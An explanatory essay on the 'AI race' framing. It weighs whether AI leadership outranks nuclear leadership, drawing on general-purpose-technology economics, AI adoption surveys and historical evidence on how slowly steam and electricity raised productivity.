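# Does leadership in AI matter more than leadership in nuclear weapons? The general-purpose technology argument and the case against the race framing

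## The claim and its terms

The claim that leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) matters more than leadership in nuclear weapons is part of the debate over American policy towards China. AI here means software that learns from data to do work that once took human thought, such as writing, programming, translating or steering a drone. Supporters of the claim argue that because AI has so many uses, it will change every industry, as steam and electrical power did. They conclude that the country that leads in AI will become the richest and strongest, and that a country that falls behind may never catch up. Critics answer that such technologies benefit the countries that use them widely, regardless of who developed them first, and that treating AI as a race makes developers careless and governments afraid of each other.

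Marc Thiessen, a Washington Post columnist, made the claim in that paper on 17 September 2026. He argued that the AI race is as consequential as the nuclear race of the Cold War, but that falling behind in it is far more dangerous. In support he quoted Chris Brose, the president of the American defence technology company Anduril, on leads that a rival can never close. On Thiessen's account, falling behind is worse in AI because a country that does so cannot catch up. This is separate from his claim about stakes, since AI could matter as much as the bomb did and still leave a slow starter time to catch up.

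The Washington Examiner opinion piece *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* ranks the AI race above the nuclear arms race and the space race in its effect on Americans. It argues that each stage of AI development brings faster technology than the last, so every American delay puts China further ahead. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, by Frederick Kempe, who heads the Washington think tank, makes a weaker claim. It calls this the most consequential technology race since the dawn of the nuclear age, which leaves open whether it outranks the nuclear one. Kempe also thinks the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, is misleading, because that was a secret, government-run sprint in wartime, while private companies have built today's AI and their work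 will not end in a single superweapon.

### From Putin's remark to the White House

The best-known early statement of the idea came from President Vladimir Putin, who told Russian pupils about AI in a science lesson opening the school year on 1 September 2017: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." According to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), published in the Texas National Security Review, the remark moved AI from the laboratory to the forefront of international politics. Putin did not urge a race, although people now quote the remark in favour of one. As Meyer reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017), he called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and said that Russia, if it led, would share its knowledge with the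 whole world as it shares its nuclear technology.

In the United States the idea became policy in 2025. President Donald Trump rescinded an order by his predecessor, Joe Biden, that had required AI companies to report on safety, and on 23 July the White House released a plan titled *Winning the Race*. The White House's page for the plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance". The plan's opening lines, which Asia Times reprinted, justify the race on the grounds that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" (roughly, the companies, computing power and users that surround the technology) will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. They also liken the contest to the space race, which America won. Trump added, in a statement reported in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win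 AI race'*, that AI could reshape the global balance of power and create new industries, and he called unchallenged technological dominance a matter of national security.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), a paper by two law professors who reject the argument, collects examples of American politicians using it. Vice President JD Vance feared that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of systems because "speed wins". He accepted that this risked imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully pursue the aims its developers intend, but judged the risk of moving too slowly to be greater. Both parties use the argument. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Democrats in the Senate, warned that a country behind China on AI would fall behind economically,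 militarily, scientifically and educationally. Industry lobbyists also invoked China when they asked Congress to bar the states from regulating AI for ten years.

In March 2026 Trump presented AI as the key to military and economic supremacy, and his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the leading nation in AI would become the leading military power, according to the National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy*. In August Trump called AI bigger than the internet "by many times" in an interview that Dincel summarised in *Trump says 'can't let China beat us' at AI, crypto* (2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins", and suggested that winning would itself help with the dangers, according to the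 Associated Press in *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). At the White House later that month, he said that such a race has a winner and a loser and no second place, according to the Russian newspaper report *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (Moskovsky Komsomolets, 2026).

### Leading, competing and racing

Leadership in AI could mean having the best frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), owning the most computing power, or being ahead in military use or in diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms and industries. One country need not come first in all four. Trump holds that the United States leads China by a lot. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that "China is going to win the AI race", and pointed to Beijing's looser rules, energy subsidies and direct help for Chinese companies. Both could be right if Trump means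 today's models and Huang means the conditions for building and using future ones. The Atlantic Council essay also quotes Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a technology specialist at the same think tank, who sees a Chinese advantage in application because Beijing gives every sector directions and incentives to adopt AI.

Nuclear leadership is easier to define. It means having more or better nuclear weapons than any rival. The clearest case was the United States from 1945 to 1949, when no other country had any. Once a rival has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, a lead no longer makes it safe to attack that rival. *Please don't win the AI race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that during the Cold War, "regardless of how much it fell behind, the USSR was untouchable", because no defence could stop even a fairly backward arsenal from destroying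 American cities. People who consider a lag in AI more dangerous than a lag in nuclear weapons must assume either that a country behind in AI has no similar protection, or that AI could remove the protection that nuclear weapons provide.

Politicians and journalists also use "competition", "race" and "arms race" interchangeably. In a competition, rivals seek customers, talent or influence at each other's expense, but there is no set end and several can do well at once, as carmakers do. A race has a finish line, and the prize goes to whoever crosses it first. The space race had a finish line once both sides were trying to put a person on the Moon. An arms race doesn't need one. It is a period when rivals build up military power unusually fast in response to each other. Chris McGuire, a former official in the Biden administration, wrote in the Financial Times that the consequences of losing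 the "AI arms race" are "no longer theoretical", as quoted in the NonZero Newsletter. His phrase describes a military build-up as if it were a race that one side can lose.

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest that the fastest side wins. Arbel and Tokson object that AI has no endpoint like planting a flag on the Moon. They argue that one side could win a military AI race permanently only by conquering the other, by destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it indefinitely, or by threatening it with annihilation until it submits. They doubt that politicians who talk of winning have this in mind, and think that any who do should say so.

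### The argument in five steps

Set out in order, the case for putting AI leadership above nuclear leadership looks like this:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. General-purpose technologies decide which countries are powerful.
3. The power that comes from AI outweighs what nuclear weapons give.
4. The advantage goes to whichever country is first, and it lasts.
5. Therefore speed comes before caution.

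Economists call a technology general-purpose when it keeps improving long after its invention, most industries find a use for it, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity met all three criteria. Generators and motors became cheaper and better, factories, railways and homes came to run on electricity, and it made possible new devices such as the radio. Nuclear weapons improved enormously within twenty years of their invention, but they don't qualify because only armed forces had a use for them.

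Critics reject different steps of the argument. Some reject the first step because they expect AI to stay useful for a limited range of tasks, or to be too unreliable to change how most industries work. A critic can also accept that AI will be as widely used as electricity but deny that such a technology determines which country is strongest. Arbel and Tokson come close to this view when they call an American lead worth having but no different in kind from a lead in any other globally competitive industry. They also question the nuclear comparison, arguing that even very advanced AI might fail to disarm a nuclear power, since China, like the United States and Russia, has many nuclear systems that are not networked and are hard to disrupt.

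Two groups dispute the idea that being first brings a lasting advantage. Those who study diffusion argue that the gains go to the country that uses a technology most widely, which may not be the one that invented it. Others, including Arbel and Tokson, argue that knowledge about AI leaks too quickly for anyone to keep it, through published papers, researchers who change employers, and rivals who copy a model's outputs. Either view is compatible with thinking that AI is the most important technology of the century.

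Many critics attack only the conclusion, "speed comes before caution," because it does not follow from the other four statements without three further assumptions. The first is that China would press on if the United States slowed down. Alvin Wang Graylin rejects this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, calling it one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries. The second is that caution uses up the lead. Arbel and Tokson prefer to define leadership as having AI that is safe and reliable as well as capable, and by that definition a developer who tests a system carefully adds to the lead. The third is that the winner will be able to control what it has built.

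### Slow growth or a sudden jump

The same five sentences can express two different forecasts. In the economic one, firms, hospitals and armies adopt AI over years, as earlier generations adopted steam and electricity over decades. Output per worker rises, and the country where it rises most can afford more research, more industry and more weapons. Schumer's warning about falling behind everywhere fits this forecast. So does the worry of Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, who said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that if China came to dominate the chips, models and services that the world's AI runs on, they would have the values of its Communist Party built into them. On this view, nuclear weapons still deter, but AI matters more because wealth and influence matter every day, while nuclear weapons matter chiefly in the rare crisis that might lead to war between great powers.

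The other forecast depends on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert views, calls it the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI eventually to do most AI research itself, so that even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. They expect the leader then to use the same systems to develop weapons. The survey's examples include cyberattacks that could disable a rival's means of retaliation, missile defences good enough to undo mutual deterrence, and large swarms of coordinated drones. This would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, and it could use that advantage to shut down every other AI programme by threat or by force. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent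 adherent quoted in the survey, thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

Amadori and colleagues describe two other schools. Adherents of the extinction doctrine agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, so whoever builds it first would gain nothing. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over some or most human tasks and bring large gains for science and growth, but not to give one country a weapon that lets it prevail over all the others. They accept the pace of the economic forecast but not always its political conclusions, since most of them do not expect AI to overturn the existing order among states.

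The economic and the sudden versions call for different evidence at every step:

| Step | If change is slow and economic | If superintelligence arrives suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| AI is general-purpose | Do most industries use AI, and does their output rise? | Can AI do AI research? Its use in other industries matters little. |
| Such technologies decide national power | Did steam or electricity change which country led? | Could superintelligence produce weapons that no rival can resist? |
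| AI power outweighs nuclear weapons | Does a bigger economy give a state more than deterrence does? | Could AI find, disable or block a rival's retaliatory forces? |
| The first country keeps its advantage | Do pioneers stay ahead once other countries adopt? | Does the leader's research speed up faster than rivals can copy it? |
| Speed comes before caution | How much growth does a delay cost, and how much harm does it prevent? | Would a rival overtake during a pause, and can anyone control the system? |

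Evidence for one version can therefore have no bearing on the other. People who expect a sudden jump can accept that electricity spread slowly without changing their view, because they believe that a technology able to improve itself has no precedent. A model's success on harder and harder tests does not show that a country's factories and offices are producing more.

People who make the claim seldom say which version they mean. The Washington Examiner piece describes Xi Jinping, China's leader, as building a superweapon, while Trump speaks of new industries in his Action Plan statement, yet both lead to the same demand for speed. The lead Brose describes, which a rival can never close, fits most easily with the sudden version, in which being ahead helps the leader get further ahead. In the economic version, a permanent lead needs some further cause, such as control of the world's technical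 standards, because countries that were late to a new technology have often caught up by buying it, copying it or learning to use it better.

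## Whether AI is a general-purpose technology

The argument that leadership in AI matters more than leadership in nuclear weapons starts by classing AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power and electricity. To qualify, AI must keep improving, be widely used and lead to further inventions. There is strong evidence that it keeps improving. Estimates of how widely it is used depend heavily on what counts as use, and there is still little evidence that it leads to further inventions.

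### How one invention pays for the next

In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992, published in the Journal of Econometrics in 1995), Bresnahan and Trajtenberg explained why the three marks occur together. When the core technology improves, other industries find it worthwhile to invent products that run on it. Those products bring more business to the technology's makers, which makes it profitable for them to improve it again.

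Suppose a better AI model would cost its developer $60 million. Hospitals, insurers and shipping firms could each spend $30 million to develop a product that uses AI. With the old model, each product would bring in only $25 million, so nobody develops one. With the new model, each would bring in $60 million, a profit of $30 million. The three profits add up to $90 million, which is more than the new model costs, so the project is worth doing. But the developer has to leave some of the profit to its customers. If it can charge them half, it would collect only $45 million, which is less than the model costs, so it doesn't build the model.

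If two more industries with the same figures join, the developer collects $75 million and goes ahead, and each of the five industries keeps $15 million. The two newcomers have made the first three $45 million better off in total, but nobody pays them for it. So a firm deciding whether to build on AI and a developer deciding whether to improve the model both ignore the part of the benefit that goes to others. Ruttan (2008), in *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity*, quotes Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's conclusion that ordinary market dealings may produce innovation that is "too little and too late", and argues that governments must therefore pay for some of it.

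Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, use similar reasoning to decide which technologies deserve a government's attention. Their examples include electricity from 1890 to 1920 and American railways from 1850 to 1890. The benefits of these technologies spread so widely that private investors had too little reason to fund them. They note that nuclear weapons, however important, may score low on this test because the state that builds them already takes the benefits into account.

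AI developers don't look short of money. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* projected that big technology firms would spend $5 trillion on infrastructure for AI services by 2030. Any shortfall is more likely to be among users. A hospital that reorganises its work around AI bears the whole cost of working out how, and other hospitals can then copy it for free.

### Improvement

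As recently as 2006, researchers struggled to train neural networks (the layered models behind modern AI) with more than two hidden layers. Six years later a team in Toronto trained one with eight and clearly beat earlier systems at recognising images. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) trace the progress since then to single models that can write programs, translate and solve some advanced mathematical problems. The largest models now take more than ten billion times as much computing to build as the largest of 2010. Since late 2024 developers have also been able to improve results by letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

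OpenAI sells these models, but few critics deny that they have improved. The paper acknowledges that progress has favoured problems with clear right and wrong answers, such as those in mathematics and science. Much paid work has no answer that a computer can check.

Improvement can also stop. Ruttan gives the example of coal-fired power stations, which got steadily better until about 1960, when boilers could not withstand higher temperatures and pressures. Nobody can rule out a similar limit for AI, though it has not reached one yet.

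### Spread across industries

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) examined jobs task by task to judge how widely language models could spread. Its title plays on the name of OpenAI's models and the economists' abbreviation for general-purpose technology. Human raters and GPT-4 assessed the tasks listed for each occupation in a US government database, marking a task as "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. About 80% of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and about 19% had jobs in which at least half were.

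The usual objection is that exposure to AI does not mean use of it. The raters judged what was technically possible, often in occupations they had never worked in, and did not consider price, law, or whether customers would accept AI. Several of the researchers also worked at OpenAI. But the study did make a rough forecast. It found the highest exposure in information-processing industries and low exposure in farming, mining and manufacturing, and use has so far roughly followed that order. According to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, 39.7% of firms in the information sector (publishing, software and the like) used AI in early May 2026, as did 33.9% in finance and insurance, compared with about 14% in retail.

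Job advertisements come closer to actual behaviour because an employer must want a skill enough to pay for it. In *Could machine learning be a general purpose technology?* (2023), Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis used them to compare emerging technologies by how widely demand for the relevant skills had spread across industries and how often it came with research work. Machine learning and related data skills looked more like a general-purpose technology than the other candidates. But the advertisements date from before ChatGPT, and a firm that buys a chatbot subscription may never advertise for anyone to run it.

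The best evidence on AI use comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys American businesses every two weeks. Tran (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reports that 22% of businesses used AI at the end of July 2026, up four percentage points since the start of the year, and that businesses' plans implied a further rise of three points within six months. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a much higher figure for September, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product or service. That figure seems to come from Ramp, a financial technology company that can see what its customers buy, but those customers are not a representative sample of American business.

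Other surveys give different results, and Allen (2026) compares several in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note. Most firms in the Census sample, and in the economy, are small, but the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employees provide over half of all jobs, so it matters whether a survey counts firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyses a special Census questionnaire on AI, reports the Census result both ways.

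| What the figure counts | Source | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses using AI (Census) | Tran | July 2026 | 22% |
| US businesses using AI (Census) | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI in their jobs | Allen | Nov 2025 | 41% |
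| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives | Allen | Nov 2025 | 78% |
| Businesses paying for AI | FRED Blog | Sept 2026 | over 50% |

Allen thinks that differences in sampling and weighting explain much of the gap between the surveys. They can't easily explain all of it, since weighting the Census answers by employees raises the figure only from 18% to 32%, well below the executives' 78%. The wording of the question probably matters too. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", then began asking about any business function. Reported use in manufacturing rose by 7.5 points when the question changed, to about two and a half times its previous level. Allen suggests that Census respondents may still count only substantial uses, and that executives may feel pressure to report AI as a sign of efficiency.

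The wording of the survey question also affects the sceptical case. The Mint article used data from the old question to argue that adoption had flattened, citing a one-point fall in the employment-weighted share to 11%. The old and new questions don't produce a continuous series, but the share measured by the new question has since risen. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found use between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May, and Tran reported 22% less than three months later.

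Regional surveys show faster growth. The New York Fed found that more than 60% of service firms in its region used AI in 2026, up from 40% a year earlier, and about half of manufacturers did, up from 26%, according to Human Progress' *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs*. But a small share of the workers at those firms accounted for most of the use.

This use is wide but, for most firms, shallow. Tran notes that about half of the businesses using AI in February did not appear to use it for any particular task. Among the adopters in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. By Allen's figures, only 12% of workers used generative AI daily in November 2025, less than a third of those who used it at all. Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, reports that most firms without AI say it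 does not apply to what they do.

The respondents may be right, or they may be judging AI by today's products, before anyone has invented one for their trade. A survey cannot show which is the case.

### Inventions in the industries that use it

Researchers usually look for these inventions in patents. For *Inventing AI* (2020), the United States Patent and Trademark Office used software to find patents that involve AI and sorted them by technical field. These patents appeared in roughly a tenth of the office's technology subclasses in 1976 and in more than 42% by 2018. The office defined AI broadly, including planning and control systems, and a patent does not show that anyone sells or uses the invention.

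Economists also measure how general an invention is by the patents that later cite it. A common index squares each field's share of those citations and subtracts the sum of the squares from one. An invention cited by only one field scores 0, and one cited equally by four fields scores 0.75. *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?* (Moser and Nicholas, 2004) applied the index to patents from the 1920s and found that electrical inventions scored lower than those in other fields. Citations probably miss much of what happened when factories changed over to electric motors, though electricity may instead have been less general than people suppose. If citations do miss this, neither a high nor a low score for AI would prove much.

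A better clue is the exposure study's estimate that workers could do about 15% of tasks much faster with a language model alone, and around half with additional software built on top of the model. Most of the exposure therefore depends on products that people in law, medicine or logistics still have to develop, which are the inventions the theory requires.

A New York Fed study found that 46% of small businesses used AI, and about half of those had at least partly integrated it into their processes, according to TechRadar's *Small businesses that adopt AI are more optimistic about growth, revenue, and employment*. Pruet and colleagues compare the present with the early use of electricity in factories, when owners replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in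 four countries, and nine in ten reported no effect from AI on jobs or productivity over the past three years.

### The atom as a general-purpose technology

In the 1950s many people expected nuclear fission to transform industry. President Dwight Eisenhower, in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, promised that it would be used in farming, medicine and power generation. A year later Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Ford exhibited a model of a car designed to run on a small reactor in the back. The US government spent about a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered bomber, launched a nuclear cargo ship, and set off nuclear explosions underground to see whether they could release natural gas.

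The bomber never flew on nuclear power, the nuclear cargo ship cost too much to run, and the natural gas released by underground nuclear explosions was radioactive. Fission is now used mainly for electricity generation, naval propulsion, medicine and weapons, and has a few smaller uses, such as in smoke detectors.

Much of the reason is physical. A reactor produces dangerous radiation along with heat, and the shielding is so heavy that a reactor is practical in a submarine or a power station but not in a car. Reactors are also cheaper per unit of power when they are large, so an inventor could not buy a small one and experiment. Governments restricted the fuel and licensed the operators because of the risk of accidents and bombs.

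An economic reason also follows from the mechanism in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg. Most industries get fission's output as electricity, which is the same whether it comes from a reactor or from coal, so a textile mill had nothing new to invent when its supplier switched to nuclear power. The mill would have gained from cheaper electricity, but nuclear power never provided it. Without new inventions in the user industries, reactor builders had no growing customer base to pay for better reactors.

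*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, found that scholars often contrast AI with nuclear weapons. That comparison is a little too easy as a test of whether AI is a general-purpose technology. Civilian fission is a harder test because it looked general in 1955, with rapid progress, government prototypes and a long list of imaginable uses. The list didn't show whether users would find those uses worth the cost. An exposure study lists the possible uses of AI far more carefully, but it doesn't show whether users will find them worth the cost either.

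Firms in many industries already pay for AI with their own money, which is one sign of a general-purpose technology that fission lacked. AI is also cheap to try. When the New York Fed asked firms why they had not adopted it, cost was the reason they gave least often, according to the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics. AI may still become indispensable only in software, finance and other desk work and stay marginal on farms and building sites, but even then its use would be far broader than fission's.

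Forecasts have erred in the other direction too. Ruttan predicted in 2008 that historians of American technology in the first half of this century would write about incremental improvements rather than a revolutionary general-purpose technology. He doubted that private investors had the patience to produce one. If AI qualifies, he was wrong about both the technology and the investors, since private companies built most of today's AI systems.

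### What the label proves

Ruttan also counted nuclear power as a general-purpose technology, along with vaccines, plant breeding and observation of the Earth from space. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar listed 24 such technologies since prehistory, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology, which had barely reached the market. Critics can fairly say that the category is so loose that almost anything fits. If it includes nuclear power, calling AI a general-purpose technology doesn't distinguish it from nuclear technology.

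One can answer them by dropping the label and asking how far a technology has each of the three marks. Nuclear power improved for a time and then got more expensive in many countries, and it prompted few inventions in the industries it supplied. AI does better on improvement and breadth. It is too early to rank AI beside electricity in prompting inventions in other industries, so any such ranking now is a forecast.

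Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018), suggest instead that AI may matter most as a method of invention. They sorted AI publications and patents from 1990 to 2015 into robotics, systems built on hand-written rules, and systems that learn from data. After 2009, research on learning systems shifted sharply towards applications outside computer science. Their older example of such a method is hybrid corn, a technique for breeding a suitable variety for each region. AI that predicts protein shapes is similar, since biologists use it to look for many different drugs.

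A survey of firms would largely miss this, because the Census figure would hardly move if a few hundred laboratories discovered new materials twice as fast. Pruet and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, so that by 2040 the field has made as much progress as it would in a century at today's pace. They offer no evidence that this will happen. Even if AI produced ideas faster, running experiments and clinical trials and building factories would still take time.

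AI can be both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention, but the two roles favor different countries. A country needs millions of firms that know how to use AI if the gains come from ordinary use, but if they come from research, a few laboratories with the best models could be enough, and being first would matter more.

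## How long steam and electricity took to raise productivity

Steam and electricity spread for decades before they raised productivity much. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) puts the lag at about eighty years for steam in Britain, counting from James Watt's engine, and about forty for electricity in the United States, counting from the first commercial power stations. If AI follows the same course, it will add little to national wealth for years, however good the models are. It may well raise productivity sooner, since most offices need no new machinery to use it. But so far the measured gains have been on particular tasks, with very little across whole economies.

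### Growth accounting

Growth in total factor productivity is the part of a country's output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Economists estimate how much growth came from people working more hours and how much from extra machines and buildings, then subtract both from the total. The remainder includes gains from better technology and organisation, as well as any errors in the data.

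A new technology adds to output per worker in two ways. Workers get more equipment of the new kind, and the industry that supplies it learns to do so more cheaply. Crafts adds the two together:

contribution to growth = (the equipment's share of national income × growth of that equipment per worker) + (the supplying industry's output as a share of GDP × growth of its total factor productivity)

Between 1850 and 1870, railways added 0.26 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker. Of this, 0.12 points came from railway capital per worker, which grew by 5.9% a year and is weighted by railway profits as a share of GDP (2.1%). The other 0.14 points came from the railways' total factor productivity, which grew by 3.5% a year and is weighted by railway output relative to GDP (4%).

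Because the formula multiplies growth by size, a small industry can grow quickly without adding much to the national figure. Between 1830 and 1850, railway capital per worker grew by nearly 23% a year, but this added only 0.14 percentage points because railway profits were still 0.6% of GDP. Likewise, doubling the computing power used for AI adds to measured growth only in proportion to what it earns.

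### Steam

Crafts estimated how many percentage points a year steam contributed to the growth of British output per worker in each period from 1760 to 1910.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none yet | negligible | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none yet | negligible | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | negligible | 0.20 |
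| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Between 1760 and 1830, a period that includes most of the Industrial Revolution, steam raised output per worker by about 1% in total. Between 1850 and 1870, it added more than 8%. Crafts's accounts imply that output per worker grew by about 1.15% a year between 1831 and 1873, so even at its peak steam supplied little more than a third of the growth.

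Early steam engines were too expensive to run. Watt's engine, patented in 1769, worked at low pressure and burned 12.5 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower. Waterwheels remained good value and still supplied as much power as steam in 1830. A horsepower of steam cost a Manchester textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines used far less coal but needed stronger boilers, and textile mills had no boiler that made these engines worthwhile until the early 1840s. The annual cost per horsepower then fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

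Steamships needed the same improvement to become profitable on long voyages. An early steamship carried so much coal that it had little room for cargo, and even in 1870 a voyage of more than about 3,500 miles was unprofitable. By the 1890s steamships could trade profitably between Britain and the Far East.

Crafts's formula does not credit steam with the gains made when a cheaper, steadier engine let a manufacturer build a bigger and better-organised factory. Earlier historians thought such gains were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. The gains were probably larger after that, so counting them would increase steam's estimated effect on productivity but would not show it happening any earlier.

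The formula can also overstate a technology's contribution. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that investors in railways would otherwise have earned a normal return elsewhere, so only the productivity part of the contribution is due to the new technology. Counting only that part lowers steam's peak contribution from 0.41 points a year to 0.21 but hardly changes its timing.

Computers raised productivity growth sooner than steam did, and by more. Crafts estimates that computers, software and telecoms equipment were already adding 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. Part of the difference from steam comes from measurement, because American statisticians adjusted computer prices for rising quality and nobody did the same for steam engines. Crafts puts the effect of that adjustment at a little under 0.2 points, which still leaves computers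 ahead. Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate in economics, joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why people had expected so much of computers.

### Electricity

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David compared computers with electric power to explain why rapid innovation had brought such "disappointingly slow gains in measured productivity". Unlike early steam engines, electric motors were good enough for most factory work within a few years, but productivity was slow to rise because owners had built their factories around steam.

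*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what had to change. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling on every floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

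Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, belts and layout. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Electricity let such a mill draw power from a distant river but did not change the work inside.

In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. They could switch off a group that was not in use, and they typically burned 20% to 25% less coal. This cut the cost of making a product by less than 1%, because fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of that cost.

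The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor. With no shafts overhead, a manufacturer could arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials moved steadily from one to the next. Cranes could travel anywhere in the building. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so new factories could be lighter and cheaper, as well as brighter and cleaner. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as the old system.

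Pioneers knew about these gains early. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports from manufacturers who had often raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. He relied on enthusiasts' own accounts, but later events supported them. But nearly two decades passed before the gain appeared in the figures for American manufacturing as a whole, as these numbers from Devine show.

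| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | over 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors went from supplying almost none of factory power to more than half. Over the same period, output per hour grew no faster than before, and output per unit of capital fell. Output per hour then rose by more than 70% in ten years. An observer in 1919 could therefore have concluded from the productivity record that electricity had failed, or expected the gains too soon by looking only at adoption.

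David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found the same break in manufacturing's total factor productivity, which grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups, so they must have shared a cause. Electricity fits this pattern, and the industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital.

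At the same time, war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. By the early 1920s, industrial workers' real hourly wages were 50% to 70% higher than ten years before, which gave employers a strong reason to get more out of each worker. David and Wright think the productivity surge of the 1920s needed both electrification and higher wages, along with a good climate for investment. Electricity therefore explains only part of the surge, and a country could adopt AI widely without getting one as large.

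### Why the gains come late

Many American manufacturers had usable steam-powered factories that weren't worth scrapping for a new system, so the best layouts appeared mostly in new buildings. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, which had pulleys where a motor should go. In 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30% of their range to motors. Until power companies grew large enough to sell cheap electricity, a factory that wanted motors usually had to generate its own. In 1909 factories generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought the power for 57% of it.

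Skill was scarce too. A factory gained little from motors unless someone worked out where to put the machines. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering work for free, because customers who knew how to use electricity would buy more of it.

This kind of preparation can make productivity look worse than it is. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day, and it moves five of them to redesigning its work around a new technology. Output drops to 95 units with the same 100 workers, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The five are producing a better way of working, but national accounts leave out most investment of this kind. If the redesign later lets the firm make 115 units a day, measured productivity rises by about a fifth from its low point, and some of that rise is a return on the earlier work.

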